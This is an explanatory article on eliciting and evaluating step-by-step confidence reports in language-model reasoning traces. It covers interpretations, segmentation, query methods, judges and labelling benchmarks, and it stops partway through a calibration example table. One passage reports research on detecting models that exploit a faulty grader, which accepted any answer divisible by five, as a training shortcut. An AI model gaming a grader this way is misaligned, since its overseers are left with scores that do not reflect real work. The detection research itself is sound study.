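# Step-by-step confidence reports in long chains of thought: how to measure them and whether they track the reasoning

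## What is a step-by-step confidence report, and what could it track?

A step-by-step confidence report is a record of how sure a language model says it is as it works through a problem. The model might write "90%" after one line of algebra, "I'm fairly sure" after another, and "wait, let me recheck" after the next, instead of giving one figure after the answer. What these reports track is an open question. They would help catch mistakes if the stated confidence dropped when the reasoning went wrong, but not if it merely rose as the text neared its end. The two kinds of report can look much the same to a reader.

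People and software already act on these signals. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 84% of the time when it began "I'm pretty confident it's". *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (Theron, 2026) describes programs that ask a model for its confidence after each step and use the reply to decide whether to continue, backtrack or drop a line of work. *TrigReason* (2026) pairs a small reasoning model with a large one and scans the small model's text for phrases of hesitation.

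### Tokens, traces, hidden states and probes

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it computes a probability for every token that could come next. These probabilities reflect the model's confidence in the wording, which can differ from its confidence in the claim. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) point out in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* that a claim with many possible paraphrases can get a low probability in each of them, however sure the model is of the claim itself. A false sentence can also get a high probability if each word follows naturally from the ones before it. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows" in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*

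The chain of thought, or trace, is the text a model writes while working on a problem, before its final answer. Researchers cut it into steps, which may be sentences, paragraphs or numbered lines. An ordinary instruction-tuned model (one trained to follow requests) will write a trace if the user asks for it, usually a short derivation that goes straight from question to answer. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, are trained further to write long traces by default. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that in these longer traces the model tries other approaches, checks its answer and backtracks on earlier steps. It also writes "I think" and "maybe", which other models rarely do in their traces. Findings about short derivations may therefore not apply to long traces, where the model can retract an error several pages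 after making it.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users a summary of the trace rather than the trace itself, according to Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They used DeepSeek-R1 for their experiment because its full traces are visible.

At each token, the model computes a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers (a vector). A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict one property from those numbers. In *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, for example, Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025) trained probes to predict from a token's hidden state which tenth of the trace the token was in. They warn that such a probe may partly pick up token position and typical trace length rather than progress on the problem. More generally, a successful probe shows that the information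 is present in the hidden state, but not that the model uses it when it writes "90%".

### Five readings of one number

Suppose we give a model this problem. A train leaves at 9:40, covers 150 km at 60 km/h, stops for 15 minutes, then covers another 40 km at 80 km/h. When does it arrive? The right answer is 12:55. The invented trace below has a confidence number after each sentence, alongside some facts about the trace that we don't show the model.

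| Sentence in the trace | Reported confidence | Is this step valid? | Are all steps so far valid? | Share of the trace written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The first leg is 150 km at 60 km/h, so it takes 2.5 hours. | 85% | Yes | Yes | 17% |
| 2. That is 2 hours 50 minutes, so the first leg ends at 12:30. | 86% | No | No | 33% |
| 3. After the 15-minute stop the train leaves again at 12:45. | 89% | Yes | No | 50% |
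| 4. The second leg is 40 km at 80 km/h, which takes half an hour. | 92% | Yes | No | 67% |
| 5. Wait, let me recheck that: 40 divided by 80 is 0.5, so yes, 30 minutes. | 96% | Yes | No | 83% |
| 6. The train arrives at 13:15. | 99% | Yes | No | 100% |

The slip is in sentence 2, where two and a half hours turns into 2 hours 50 minutes. The reported numbers sail past it. Whether that counts as a failure depends on what they were supposed to mean, and there are at least five candidates:

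- This step is valid (step confidence).
- All steps so far are valid (on-track confidence).
- The final answer will be right.
- I have settled on this answer (commitment).
- I am nearly done (progress).

If the numbers report step confidence, only the 86% at sentence 2 is wrong. Every later sentence should get a high number, since 12:45 is fifteen minutes after 12:30. If they report on-track confidence, every number from sentence 2 onward is wrong. Theron asks models for both kinds of confidence after every step to keep them separate.

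In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) call a step like sentence 3 an accumulation error, meaning that it is valid in isolation but rests on a faulty earlier step. To find such steps, they link each step to its premises, the smallest set of earlier steps needed to verify it. These links separate the later steps that depend on a mistake from those that don't. Sentence 4 comes after the slip but doesn't depend on it, so their scheme counts it as correct. Sentence 6 depends on the slip through sentence 3.

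Arithmetic connects step confidence with on-track confidence. The chance that all steps so far are valid is the product of the chances that each one is valid, given that the earlier ones are. Xiong and colleagues used this in one of their prompts, which asked the model for a confidence in each step and multiplied the replies:

$$C_{\text{multi-step}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} C_i$$

Six steps at 95% each give about 74% for the whole, and a hundred steps at 99% each give about 37%. So it can be reasonable to report 99% step confidence throughout a long trace, but not 99% on-track confidence throughout. Corrections are a further complication in long traces. If the model had caught its slip in sentence 5 and redone the sum, the trace would be back on course even though not all steps so far were valid. On-track confidence, defined this way, therefore suits short derivations better than traces with many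 retractions.

A confidence report could instead predict whether the final answer will be right. An observer who spotted the slip at sentence 2 should lower that probability, but not to zero, because the model may correct the slip or a later error may cancel it. Theron reports that 231 of 2,017 traces with a verified error, about one in nine, still reached the right answer. The traces came from four instruction-tuned models, on problems that each model sometimes solved and sometimes failed.

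In the invented trace, the model rechecks a correct line and leaves the wrong one alone. By then it may well have settled on an answer. If someone repeatedly cut the trace after sentence 5 and asked for an immediate answer, getting 13:15 every time would be good evidence that the model was committed to it. A confidence number that rose with commitment would then be high, and a user would learn nothing from it about the error. Reported confidence may behave this way. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and rate their confidence, and later asked them whether to commit to the answer or abstain. In both reasoning and non-reasoning models, the rating predicted that later choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

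Progress has nothing to do with being right at all. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues define it as the length of the trace so far divided by that length plus the length still to come:

$$\text{Progress} = \frac{k}{k + |\tau|}$$

where *k* is the number of tokens written and |τ| the number remaining. At sentence 6 the model is 100% done and 0% correct. Progress can also part from commitment: a model may fix on an answer early and spend most of its trace checking it.

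The difference between these readings also shows up in real traces. Yoon and colleagues stopped a trace from the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-32B at successive points and collected an answer and a confidence at each. The model gave the correct answer, Cleisthenes, every time, but its confidence rose when it recalled a supporting fact, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again when it ruled him out. The evidence in the trace had changed, and a sensible estimate of being right could change with it. This is one example, so it doesn't show that confidence generally follows the evidence.

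### The facts and the model's own uncertainty

Researchers compare confidence reports with the facts, such as whether a step was valid or the answer was right, and with the model's internal uncertainty. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) distinguish these as factual calibration and faithful calibration in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*. A report can be well calibrated in one sense but not the other.

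*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) notes that a model that guesses at random on yes/no questions and reports 50% each time is perfectly calibrated, because it is right half the time. But its reports don't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If the model were internally near-certain on half of those questions and had no idea about the rest, reporting 50% every time would hide that difference while still matching its average accuracy. Lin and colleagues make a related point about honesty, that a model could be well calibrated by imitating a well-calibrated person without sharing that person's beliefs.

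In the opposite case, a model is sure of something false and says that it is sure, so its report is faithful but wrong. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) defines faithfulness for each assertion separately. For example, a reply might call Barack Obama an American politician and then add "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure", which states the first claim decisively and hedges the second. The reply is faithful if the model's internal confidence in the two claims differs in the same way, whether or not Obama was born in 1961.

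No one can directly measure a model's internal uncertainty, so researchers estimate it from token probabilities, from hidden states, or from how consistently the model writes the same step over several attempts. Gani and colleagues tried all three methods on reasoning models and found that the estimates differed substantially on identical traces. None of these estimates can establish whether a step is correct. In *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe that a logically flawed step can have a high token probability, while a correct step can have a low one because it is novel.

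The report may also match neither. The model generates a confidence number as text, like the rest of its output, and *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) lists other possible influences on it: patterns from training, the phrasing of the prompt, and the fluency of the reasoning just before it.

### From one number at the end to a number at each step

Researchers began by asking models short questions and having them give a single confidence rating after each answer. In 2022, Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about 10,000 arithmetic examples to state its confidence after its answer, in words or as a percentage. The target confidence for each example was the model's actual success rate on that type of problem. Its stated confidence stayed moderately calibrated on types of problem that were not in the training set.

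In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had Anthropic's models propose an answer and then judge the probability that it was true. They also trained models to predict whether they could answer a question before seeing any proposed answer. They argued that the first task concerns the world, while the second concerns the model itself.

By 2023, researchers were asking models to state their confidence. Tian and colleagues found that for chat models such as ChatGPT and GPT-4, the stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the model's answer probabilities, often with about half the calibration error. Xiong and colleagues found that most stated confidences fell between 80% and 100%, typically in multiples of five, but that the answers were right much less often than that.

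All of this work gave a single confidence score for an answer. As traces got longer, this became a problem because one score at the end doesn't show where the reasoning went wrong. When Liu and colleagues gave models feedback on individual steps instead of on the answer alone, the success rate of their corrections rose by up to 13.5%. (The step scores in that study came from comparing each step with a pool of correct solutions, not from the model's own report.) A single score also can't identify a right answer reached through bad reasoning, which step-level scoring did in *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks* (2025). Averaging over a whole trace can also hide a brief drop in confidence. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) found that sharp local drops in token confidence, around words like "wait" and "however", were associated with later errors.

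The final number is still useful. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models report their confidence at every step of long web-research tasks. At the last step, a successful run had higher confidence than a failed one about 85% of the time. Halfway through, that figure was at most 60%, where 50% is chance. One run that ended with the right answer shows why the earlier numbers were less informative. Asked to identify a headmaster who later became an ambassador, the agent reported 70%, 65%, 60% and 55% over its first four searches, then 85% when it opened the right man's page. The early numbers described search directions that it soon gave up.

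## How is a confidence report attached to each step of a long trace?

A long chain of thought has no natural breaks between steps, unlike the web-research runs, where each search ended before the next one began. To measure confidence at each step, researchers have to decide where the steps are and how to get a number at each one, and both choices limit how that number can be interpreted.

### Where to cut

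The obvious way to split a trace is by sentence, which is short enough to isolate a slip like the one in the train problem. But a 10,000-token trace has about 500 sentences, at about 20 tokens each, and many of them, such as "Hmm, let me think", make no claim that could be valid or invalid. Splitting at line breaks gives fewer and larger steps, but what counts as a step then depends on how the model formats its text. One model may start a new line for every equation, while another puts a whole derivation in one paragraph.

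Researchers can avoid this by dictating the layout. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, told two small instruction-tuned models to put each logical step on its own line. Theron required numbered steps with confidence tags after each one. Between 83% and 93% of the traces passed his format check, depending on the model, and he discarded the rest. Those were short derivations, capped at 1,536 tokens, and reasoning models may be harder to hold to a format for thousands of tokens. When Yoon and colleagues told six reasoning models to assess their confidence inside the trace, three rarely did.

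Words such as "wait" often mark a change of direction, so cutting there tends to keep each attempt in one piece. But every cut then falls where the text already shows doubt, which makes the cuts a poor sample for studying doubt. This method also misses changes of direction that no such word marks. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, looked at places where three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models gave an answer and then kept reasoning. The next word was "Wait", "But", "Hmm" or one of four similar words only 52% to 62% of the time.

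Yoon and colleagues instead cut each trace by length. They took the first 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of its tokens, which gave eleven overlapping pieces. Every trace then has the same number of measurement points, which makes it easy to average over traces of very different lengths. But a cut can land in the middle of an equation, and the 30% point may be a first attempt in one trace and a third recheck in another. In a 10,000-token trace, a mistake and its correction could both fall between two cuts. The method also needs a finished trace, because the total length isn't known until the model stops.

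Cheng and colleagues cut at answer proposals, which are sentences that put forward an answer at which the model could plausibly stop. "Therefore, I think the answer is X" counts, and "Maybe the answer is X" normally doesn't. They found these sentences with a judge, a second language model that labels text, in two stages:

1. The judge reads the question and the whole trace and lists every answer the model put forward, including ones it later rejected.
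2. A program tags each sentence that contains one of those answers. The judge reads the tagged trace and picks the tags where the model settles on an answer to the question.

For multiple-choice questions, a text-matching rule replaces the first stage. It matches stand-alone option letters but has to skip the "A" in "A benzene ring" and the "I" in "I think". The researchers then checked by hand that they had identified the last proposal in each trace.

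On mathematics problems, 91% of the sentences the judge picked were ones the researchers had labelled as proposals, and the judge found 79% of all the proposals they had labelled. On multiple-choice questions, the figures were 87% and 91%. These figures are probably a little high, because the researchers refined the judge's prompts on the same 60 labelled traces, all from one model.

The three models averaged between about six and ten proposals per trace, in traces of up to 32,768 tokens. That is few enough to query every one, and each contains a definite answer in which the model can report its confidence. But confidence isn't measured anywhere before the first proposal, which includes most of the places where an algebra mistake would happen.

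### From a step to a token

A step is a span of characters, but token probabilities and hidden states belong to tokens. The software that divides text into tokens can usually list which characters each token covers, so researchers can look up the token where a step ends. Cheng and colleagues use the last token of each proposal sentence. This is a sensible choice because the model processes text from left to right and hasn't processed the whole sentence until it reaches that token.

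A full stop and the line break after it may form a single token. If a researcher cuts the text between the two characters and feeds the first part back to the model, that part ends in a token the model never wrote. Cutting the list of tokens instead of the text avoids this.

### Numbers written in the trace

The most direct way to get a number is to demand one after every step. A prompt might be: "Number your steps. After each one, state how sure you are that it is correct, and how sure you are that everything so far is correct." With Theron's tags, the faulty line of the train problem could look like this:

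```
Step 2: That is 2 hours 50 minutes, so the first leg ends at 12:30.
[Step confidence: 95%]
[On-track: 95%]
```

A few lines of code can collect these in-line reports, and nobody has to work out which step a number belongs to. The method costs little, since the model only writes a few extra tokens. (Theron's models kept their numbers high even when a step was wrong.)

Models also write confidence numbers at points where nobody asked for one. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a trace in which the reasoning model Qwen3-14B is asked for the first UK city to be a European City of Culture. It incorrectly answers York and writes that its confidence is "around 85%" because it has heard this before. The task required a final score, which the model gave as 85, so the earlier number wasn't entirely spontaneous.

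Searching a trace for percent signs is not enough to collect its statements of confidence, because a percentage may be a quantity in the problem or may refer to one small claim. A researcher could instead give the trace to an extractor model with a prompt like this: "Copy every sentence in which the writer states how sure they are. Give the number, if there is one, and the claim it refers to."

The weakness of this method is that many steps will have no number, and the steps that do have one are unlikely to be typical. Even required scores are sometimes missing. Xi and colleagues got a usable final score from 98% of Qwen3-14B's traces on one set of trivia questions, but from only 72% on another set of factual questions. One trace can also contain several conflicting numbers, and Xi and colleagues excluded such traces when they built a training set.

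### Asking a copy of the trace

A mid-trace query does not change the original trace. The researcher copies the trace up to a chosen token, adds a question or an unfinished sentence, and records the model's output. The researcher then discards the copy and can query the same trace hundreds of times.

Cheng and colleagues add an unfinished sentence after each answer proposal, still inside the model's thinking: "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is". The model would normally complete it with one digit. Instead of taking that digit, they read the probability of every digit and compute the expected value:

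$$E = \frac{\sum_{d=0}^{9} d \cdot p(d)}{\sum_{d=0}^{9} p(d)}$$

The denominator matters only if the model gives some probability to tokens that aren't digits. Suppose the model gives probabilities of 0.2 to the digit 7, 0.5 to 8 and 0.3 to 9. The expected value is

$$7 \times 0.2 + 8 \times 0.5 + 9 \times 0.3 = 1.4 + 4.0 + 2.7 = 8.1$$

If the probabilities at the next proposal are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the expected value falls to 7.9. A model that writes its most likely digit would write 8 both times, so the written report would show no change. The expected value is finer because it reflects shifts in probability that are too small to change the digit. A scale of 0 to 9 keeps the arithmetic simple because each reply is a single token, whereas "85" may take two.

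Averaging still loses some information. A model that gives a probability of 0.9 to the digit 9 and 0.1 to the digit 0 also scores 8.1, although it is split between near-certainty and no confidence. And a score of 8.1 out of 9 can't be read as a 90% chance of being right until someone has checked such scores against actual results.

Yu and colleagues apply the same idea to the answer itself. After each line of a multiple-choice derivation, they prompt for an answer and read the probability of each option. The average probability of the model's eventual answer across the steps helped predict whether that answer was right. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing gives 50%. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the average had an AUROC of 78%, against 65%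 for a method that used only the most probable option at each step. On MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, the figures were 75% and 71%.

This works only with a fixed list of answers, and the results come from ordinary instruction-tuned models. Kumaran found answer probabilities less dependable in reasoning models, probably because the uncertainty is spread over a long trace rather than concentrated in the answer token. Once a trace contains "so it must be C", the letter C is the natural next token, even if the argument for C was weak.

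The wording of a mid-trace query also has to fit its position in the trace. "My confidence in this answer" makes sense after the model proposes an answer. After a line of algebra, there may be no answer for "this" to refer to, and the query would have to ask about the step instead. Yoon and colleagues solve this problem by adding the marker that ends the thinking section, followed by "Answer:", so that the model answers before it reports its confidence. The confidence then applies to whatever answer the model can produce at that point, which may differ from the one it would have reached if it had kept reasoning.

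Kadavath and colleagues distinguished between predicting success in advance and judging a finished answer, and *CALIBER* (2026) makes the same distinction for reasoning models. A query partway through the trace falls between the two, since the model has the problem and part of the reasoning to go on.

Different queries at the same cuts can give quite different pictures. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, tried four methods after each step of traces from a small instruction-tuned model:

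- They measured how likely the model found the correct answer.
- They sampled several answers and measured how often the model gave the most common one.
- They asked whether the answer would pass a checker, and compared the probabilities of "pass" and "not pass".
- They asked for a number.

The aim was to detect shortcuts, such as exploiting a faulty grader, on the theory that a model taking one would be confident too early. In one mathematics experiment, the grader used in training accepted any answer divisible by five. Agreement among sampled answers separated traces that used the shortcut from those that didn't with an AUROC of 94%. The stated number and the pass question both scored about 47%, no better than guessing. The likelihood of the correct answer scored 10%, so it ranked the traces mostly backwards. That makes sense, because a model exploiting this grader was becoming sure of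 a wrong answer.

### Having a second pass read the trace

A model can also assign the confidence number in a separate pass, after the text has been written. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) give a reasoning model the problem and a solver's full trace and answer, then ask for a score from 1 to 100, whose meaning depends on the instructions.

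One version has the judge look for errors, unsupported steps and flawed assumptions. A score of 50 means the answer is plausible but the reasoning doesn't establish it, and 100 means the reasoning is airtight. Another version has the judge rate how sure the solver sounds. The judge must treat the answer as fixed, not solve the problem again, and look for hedging, hesitation and self-correction. Here 100 means the solver shows no doubt. A confident but wrong trace should therefore get a low score in the first version and a high one in the second.

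Both versions give one score for the whole trace. To get a score for each step, a researcher could number the sentences and ask the judge for a list of scores: "For each numbered sentence, rate from 0 to 100 how sure the writer sounds. Do not judge whether the sentence is true." The researcher must also decide whether to show the judge the later sentences. If the judge sees them, it may lower a step's score because the model later retracted that step, and the score then no longer describes how sure the model sounded at that point.

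*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses a simpler follow-up question. The model sees the original question and its own earlier answer, and must pick one of ten phrases, from "No chance" (0% to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90% to 100%), without any reasoning. The prompt doesn't include a trace, so the model judges the answer afresh. Kumaran did include the trace when he questioned reasoning models afterwards.

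### How asking can change the number

The model reads in-line tags as it continues, so they can alter the reasoning they are supposed to record. Theron tested this by writing in the tags himself. When he put 10% after a model's first wrong step, the model fixed the error more often than when he put 95%, by 4 to 23 percentage points depending on the model. Low numbers after correct steps reduced the share of problems solved by up to 23 points. These results show that a tag's value affects the reasoning that follows, but measuring the effect of requesting tags at all would require a comparison with untagged traces.

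A mid-trace query can't affect the original trace, but it forces the model to stop early, whereas reasoning models learn to end their thinking when they have finished. Low confidence at the 10% mark might therefore reflect either the state of the reasoning or the interruption. Yoon and colleagues limited this problem by using factual questions, where an early stop does little damage. On one set, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B got 73% right with its full trace and 70% with no reasoning. An early stop does more damage on most mathematics problems, because a model stopped a tenth of the way through a long calculation can often only guess, and the confidence it reports is then its confidence in that guess.

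It is harder to tell whether the model had any view of its confidence before the question came. A model that has to complete "My confidence in this answer is" will produce something whether or not it had a view. For models that skipped the self-assessment, Yoon and colleagues had added a sentence to the trace that prompted one. When they later removed the self-assessment part from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's traces and asked for a confidence again, AUROC fell only from 78% to 76% on one dataset and from 75% to 72% on the other. So the model could work out a fairly informative number from the rest of the trace, but this doesn't show whether it had already formed a judgment or put one together when asked.

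The choice of scale also affects the reports. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a confidence from 0 to 100 after each answer. Each model's three most common numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered exactly 100 on 68% of questions, and was right on 79% of those. A scale of 0 to 20 separated right from wrong answers slightly better than 0 to 100 in every model. A scale of 60 to 100 did worse, because the numbers stayed near the top instead of spreading over the new range. On an unusual scale of 3 to 38, one model gave numbers well outside the range 21% of the time.

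These models weren't asked for a chain of thought, but reasoning models show the same pattern. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sampled ten responses per question from three models, and each model reported a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of its responses. Reported confidence clustered near the top of the scale for wrong answers too. This is a serious limitation for step-by-step reports, because if a model only ever writes 90, 95 or 100, a flat line across a trace may mean that its confidence didn't change, or that the change was too small to alter the number it writes.

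Reading probabilities seems to help. Cheng and colleagues repeated their query with a scale of 1 to 100 and with the words "low", "medium" and "high". On problems from a math competition, the three versions ranked the answer proposals in nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.91 and 0.98 (1 means identical order). So the choice of scale may matter much less for comparing points in a trace than for reading a single number as a probability. However, the test covered only small wording changes at answer proposals, not questions that ask for something different.

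### Six ways of asking, compared

In March 2026, Del and colleagues directly compared six kinds of request on three open-weight reasoning models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1). In three of them, the model gave a confidence number along with its answer, and in the other three the number came from a second pass over the trace. The figures below are AUROC, in percent, for predicting whether the final answer was right.

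| Request | Mathematics | Science and related subjects | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the answer: plain request | 73.2 | 77.2 | 70.0 |
| With the answer: check the reasoning first | 70.8 | 77.0 | 70.6 |
| With the answer: reflect on your own certainty | 69.4 | 76.1 | 71.4 |
| Second pass: plain request | 70.4 | 76.2 | 71.8 |
| Second pass: judge the reasoning | 73.8 | 76.4 | 71.5 |
| Second pass: judge how sure the solver sounds | 67.6 | 72.0 | 68.0 |

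The plain request did about as well as anything more elaborate. It came first in science and was within two points of the best in the other two columns. Judging how sure the solver sounds came last in all three. All three judges read the same traces, so the gaps between them come from their instructions.

Gaps of three or four points in the mathematics column could easily be noise. A third of the column comes from a set of only 60 competition problems, and in the main experiments the average mathematics score for a single report had a standard deviation of 2.6 points. The hedging judge's shortfall in science is less likely to be noise, because the science scores were much more stable.

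A second run helped far more than a better prompt. Del and colleagues had each model solve the problem twice, then averaged its stated confidence with the agreement between the two answers. This raised AUROC from 71% for a single report to 84% in mathematics, and by about six points in each of the other two areas.

All six variants rate the final answer, so we can't infer from them which request works best for individual steps. The two-run method is also hard to apply to steps, because two attempts at a problem rarely go through the same ones. A researcher can sample several endings from each point where the trace is cut, as Zhang and colleagues did, but this is slow. In their mathematics tests, sampling took 3.8 seconds, compared with 0.35 seconds for a method that reads probabilities directly from the model.

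### When the provider hides the trace

Most of these methods require the researcher to see the trace, and some also require editing it. Neither is possible with commercial models that show users only a summary. The table lists what each method needs.

| Method | What it needs | With only an answer and a summary |
|---|---|---|
| In-line tags | A trace that follows the format | Works only for steps in the visible answer |
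| Numbers stated unprompted | The raw trace | Finds only numbers that reach the summary or answer |
| Mid-trace query | A way to feed part of the trace back, plus token probabilities for the expected value | Doesn't work |
| Judged wording | The raw trace | Rates the wording of the summary |
| Second pass that checks the reasoning | The raw trace | Checks the summary or the written solution |
| One number after the answer | The answer | Works |
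| Agreement between repeated runs | Several answers | Works, at the cost of extra runs |

Dai and Wang got their confidence numbers by asking GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for one after the answer. A reasoning model writes this number after its reasoning, so the number can still draw on the hidden trace, but the user can't tell which part of the reasoning it depends on.

If asked, a model will usually write a step-by-step solution with a confidence after each line. It writes this solution after it has finished thinking, so the solution may leave out wrong turns, and a 95% after line 3 is weak evidence of how sure the model was when it first tried that step. Detailed studies of confidence within a trace therefore depend mainly on open-weight models, which researchers can run on their own machines and stop at any point.

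## How can the reports be tested against the reasoning?

A confidence number can be right or wrong only relative to some fact about the trace at that point, which researchers have to establish separately. Each interpretation of the number requires a different fact.

| If the number means | Compare it with | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| This step is valid | The validity of the step | A person or a judge model checks it |
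| All steps so far are valid | The position of the first wrong step | The same check, from the beginning |
| The final answer will be right | The chance of a right answer from here | Continue the trace many times |
| I have settled on this answer | Whether the answer still changes | Stop at successive points and ask for an answer |
| I am nearly done | The share of the trace still to come | Count tokens once the trace ends |

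### Marking the first wrong step

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions by twelve instruction-tuned models to mathematics problems ranging from grade school to olympiad level. Experts with doctoral-level training marked the first wrong step in each solution. Errors included miscalculations, invalid deductions, misused concepts and missing justifications. The experts stopped at the first error because it is debatable whether later steps that build on it, like sentence 3 in the train problem, count as correct.

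The experts often disagreed, even though they had a reference solution. Three experts read each solution, and a fourth and fifth were added if needed until three agreed. This process discarded about 30% of the solutions. The first three experts had agreed on 80% of the error-free solutions kept from the hardest problem set, but on only 48% of the kept solutions with an error. The benchmark therefore over-represents errors that people can agree on.

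It also shows why a correct final answer can't replace labels on individual steps. In the grade-school set, 3.5% of solutions with a correct final answer contained a wrong step, compared with 52% in the hardest set.

Experts are too slow to check thousands of traces, so researchers use a judge model and test it on ProcessBench first. The usual score is F1, the harmonic mean of two accuracies: how often the judge locates the error when there is one, and how often it reports no error when there is none. A judge that always answers "no error" gets 0% on the first and 100% on the second, so its F1 is 0.

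Theron used Claude Opus 5.5 as his judge. He gave it the reference solution, removed the confidence tags so that they couldn't influence it, and told it not to count valid reasoning from an earlier wrong result as an error. On 200 solutions from the two easier parts of ProcessBench, it located 85 of 100 errors exactly and nine more within one step, and it passed 97 of 100 correct solutions, for an F1 of about 91. He then checked 30 of his own traces without seeing the judge's verdicts, and agreed with it on 28. All 30 had wrong final answers, so he couldn't learn much about false alarms from this check.

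Judges can do much worse on harder material. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), people spent more than 500 hours labelling the steps in frontier models' solutions to recent, open-ended mathematics questions. A verifier that scored 78.3 on ProcessBench scored 37.3 on Hard2Verify. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which covers tasks where models use tools, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview judged 82% of steps correctly but found the first error only 66% of the time. So a judge that does well on school mathematics may still be unreliable at labelling other kinds of trace.

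Long traces need a different scheme, because the first error may be one that the model later retracts. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, labelled 1,236 traces from reasoning models, averaging 4,418 tokens each. The traces had too many steps for people to check one by one, so GPT-4 grouped the steps into about 16 sections per trace, and annotators marked every section that contained an error. To save the annotators time, the researchers chose traces that were likely to contain errors. A model calibrated on ordinary traces would therefore look overconfident on this set.

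If sentences that make no claim, such as "This seems reasonable", count as valid steps, a model can look accurate just by reporting 99% after each of them. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, had a model remove such sentences, then checked factual claims by web search and deductions with a logic solver. They flagged a claim as an error when the search found conflicting sources or none. That suits their tool, because a person reviews the flags, but using the flags as labels to test confidence reports would count obscure true claims as mistakes.

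### Continuing the trace, or stopping it

To estimate the chance of a right answer from a given step, researchers let a model finish the trace many times from there:

$$\hat{c}_t = \frac{\text{continuations from step } t \text{ that reach the right answer}}{\text{all continuations from step } t}$$

Suppose three of eight continuations after the slip in the train problem recover and reach 12:55. The estimated chance of recovery is 37.5%, with a standard error of 17 points, which is too large to distinguish a true chance of 40% from one of 55%. With a hundred continuations, the standard error falls to about five points.

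Some researchers use the share itself, known as a soft label. Others use a hard label, which counts a step as correct if any continuation succeeds. The faulty sentence in the train problem would then count as correct, because three continuations succeeded despite the error.

In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared hard labels with the human labels in ProcessBench. The hard labels tended to place the first error too early on problems that the continuing model usually failed, because the model couldn't reach the right answer even from correct steps. With a stronger model, the labels often placed the error too late on problems the model usually solved, because it repaired the first mistake and failed only after several more.

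These mistakes matter when researchers train a verifier on the labels. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, labelled the same 860,000 solutions twice, once by continuation and once with a judge model. The verifier trained on the continuation labels had an average F1 score of 40 on ProcessBench, and the one trained on the judge model's labels scored 47. A third verifier, trained on only 264,000 human-labelled samples, scored 57.

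A report about the final answer should be compared with the share of continuations that reach the correct answer, as long as the same model writes them under the same settings. Continuations from a stronger model would measure that model's chances of success.

This method takes a lot of compute, since sampling eight continuations from each step of a ten-step solution means generating 80. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes a faster way to find the first error, using binary search. It samples continuations from the middle of the solution. If any of them succeeds, the search moves to the second half, and otherwise to the first. A trace of 500 sentences would require sampling from about nine points. But the search relies on continuations failing after an error, and reasoning models can backtrack and still succeed.

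To test when a model commits to an answer, researchers stop the trace at successive points and ask for an immediate answer. If the train trace yields 12:50 after sentence 1 and 13:15 after every later sentence, the model appears to have settled on 13:15 at sentence 2. However, a model might answer 13:15 whenever it is stopped after sentence 5 but reach 12:55 in some continuations because it had time to recheck. An answer that stays the same under forced stops is therefore only provisional evidence of commitment.

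### Calibration error, Brier score and AUROC

The table below gives invented values for the on-track confidence in two attempts at the same problem. Attempt A is correct throughout, and attempt B goes wrong at step 3.

| Step | Confidence in A | Is A on track? | Confidence in B | Is B on track? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | Yes | 90% | Yes |
| 2 | 90% | Yes | 90% | Yes |
| 3 | 90% | Yes | 90% | No |
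| 4 | 60% | Yes | 60% | No |
| 5 | 60% | Yes | 60% | No |

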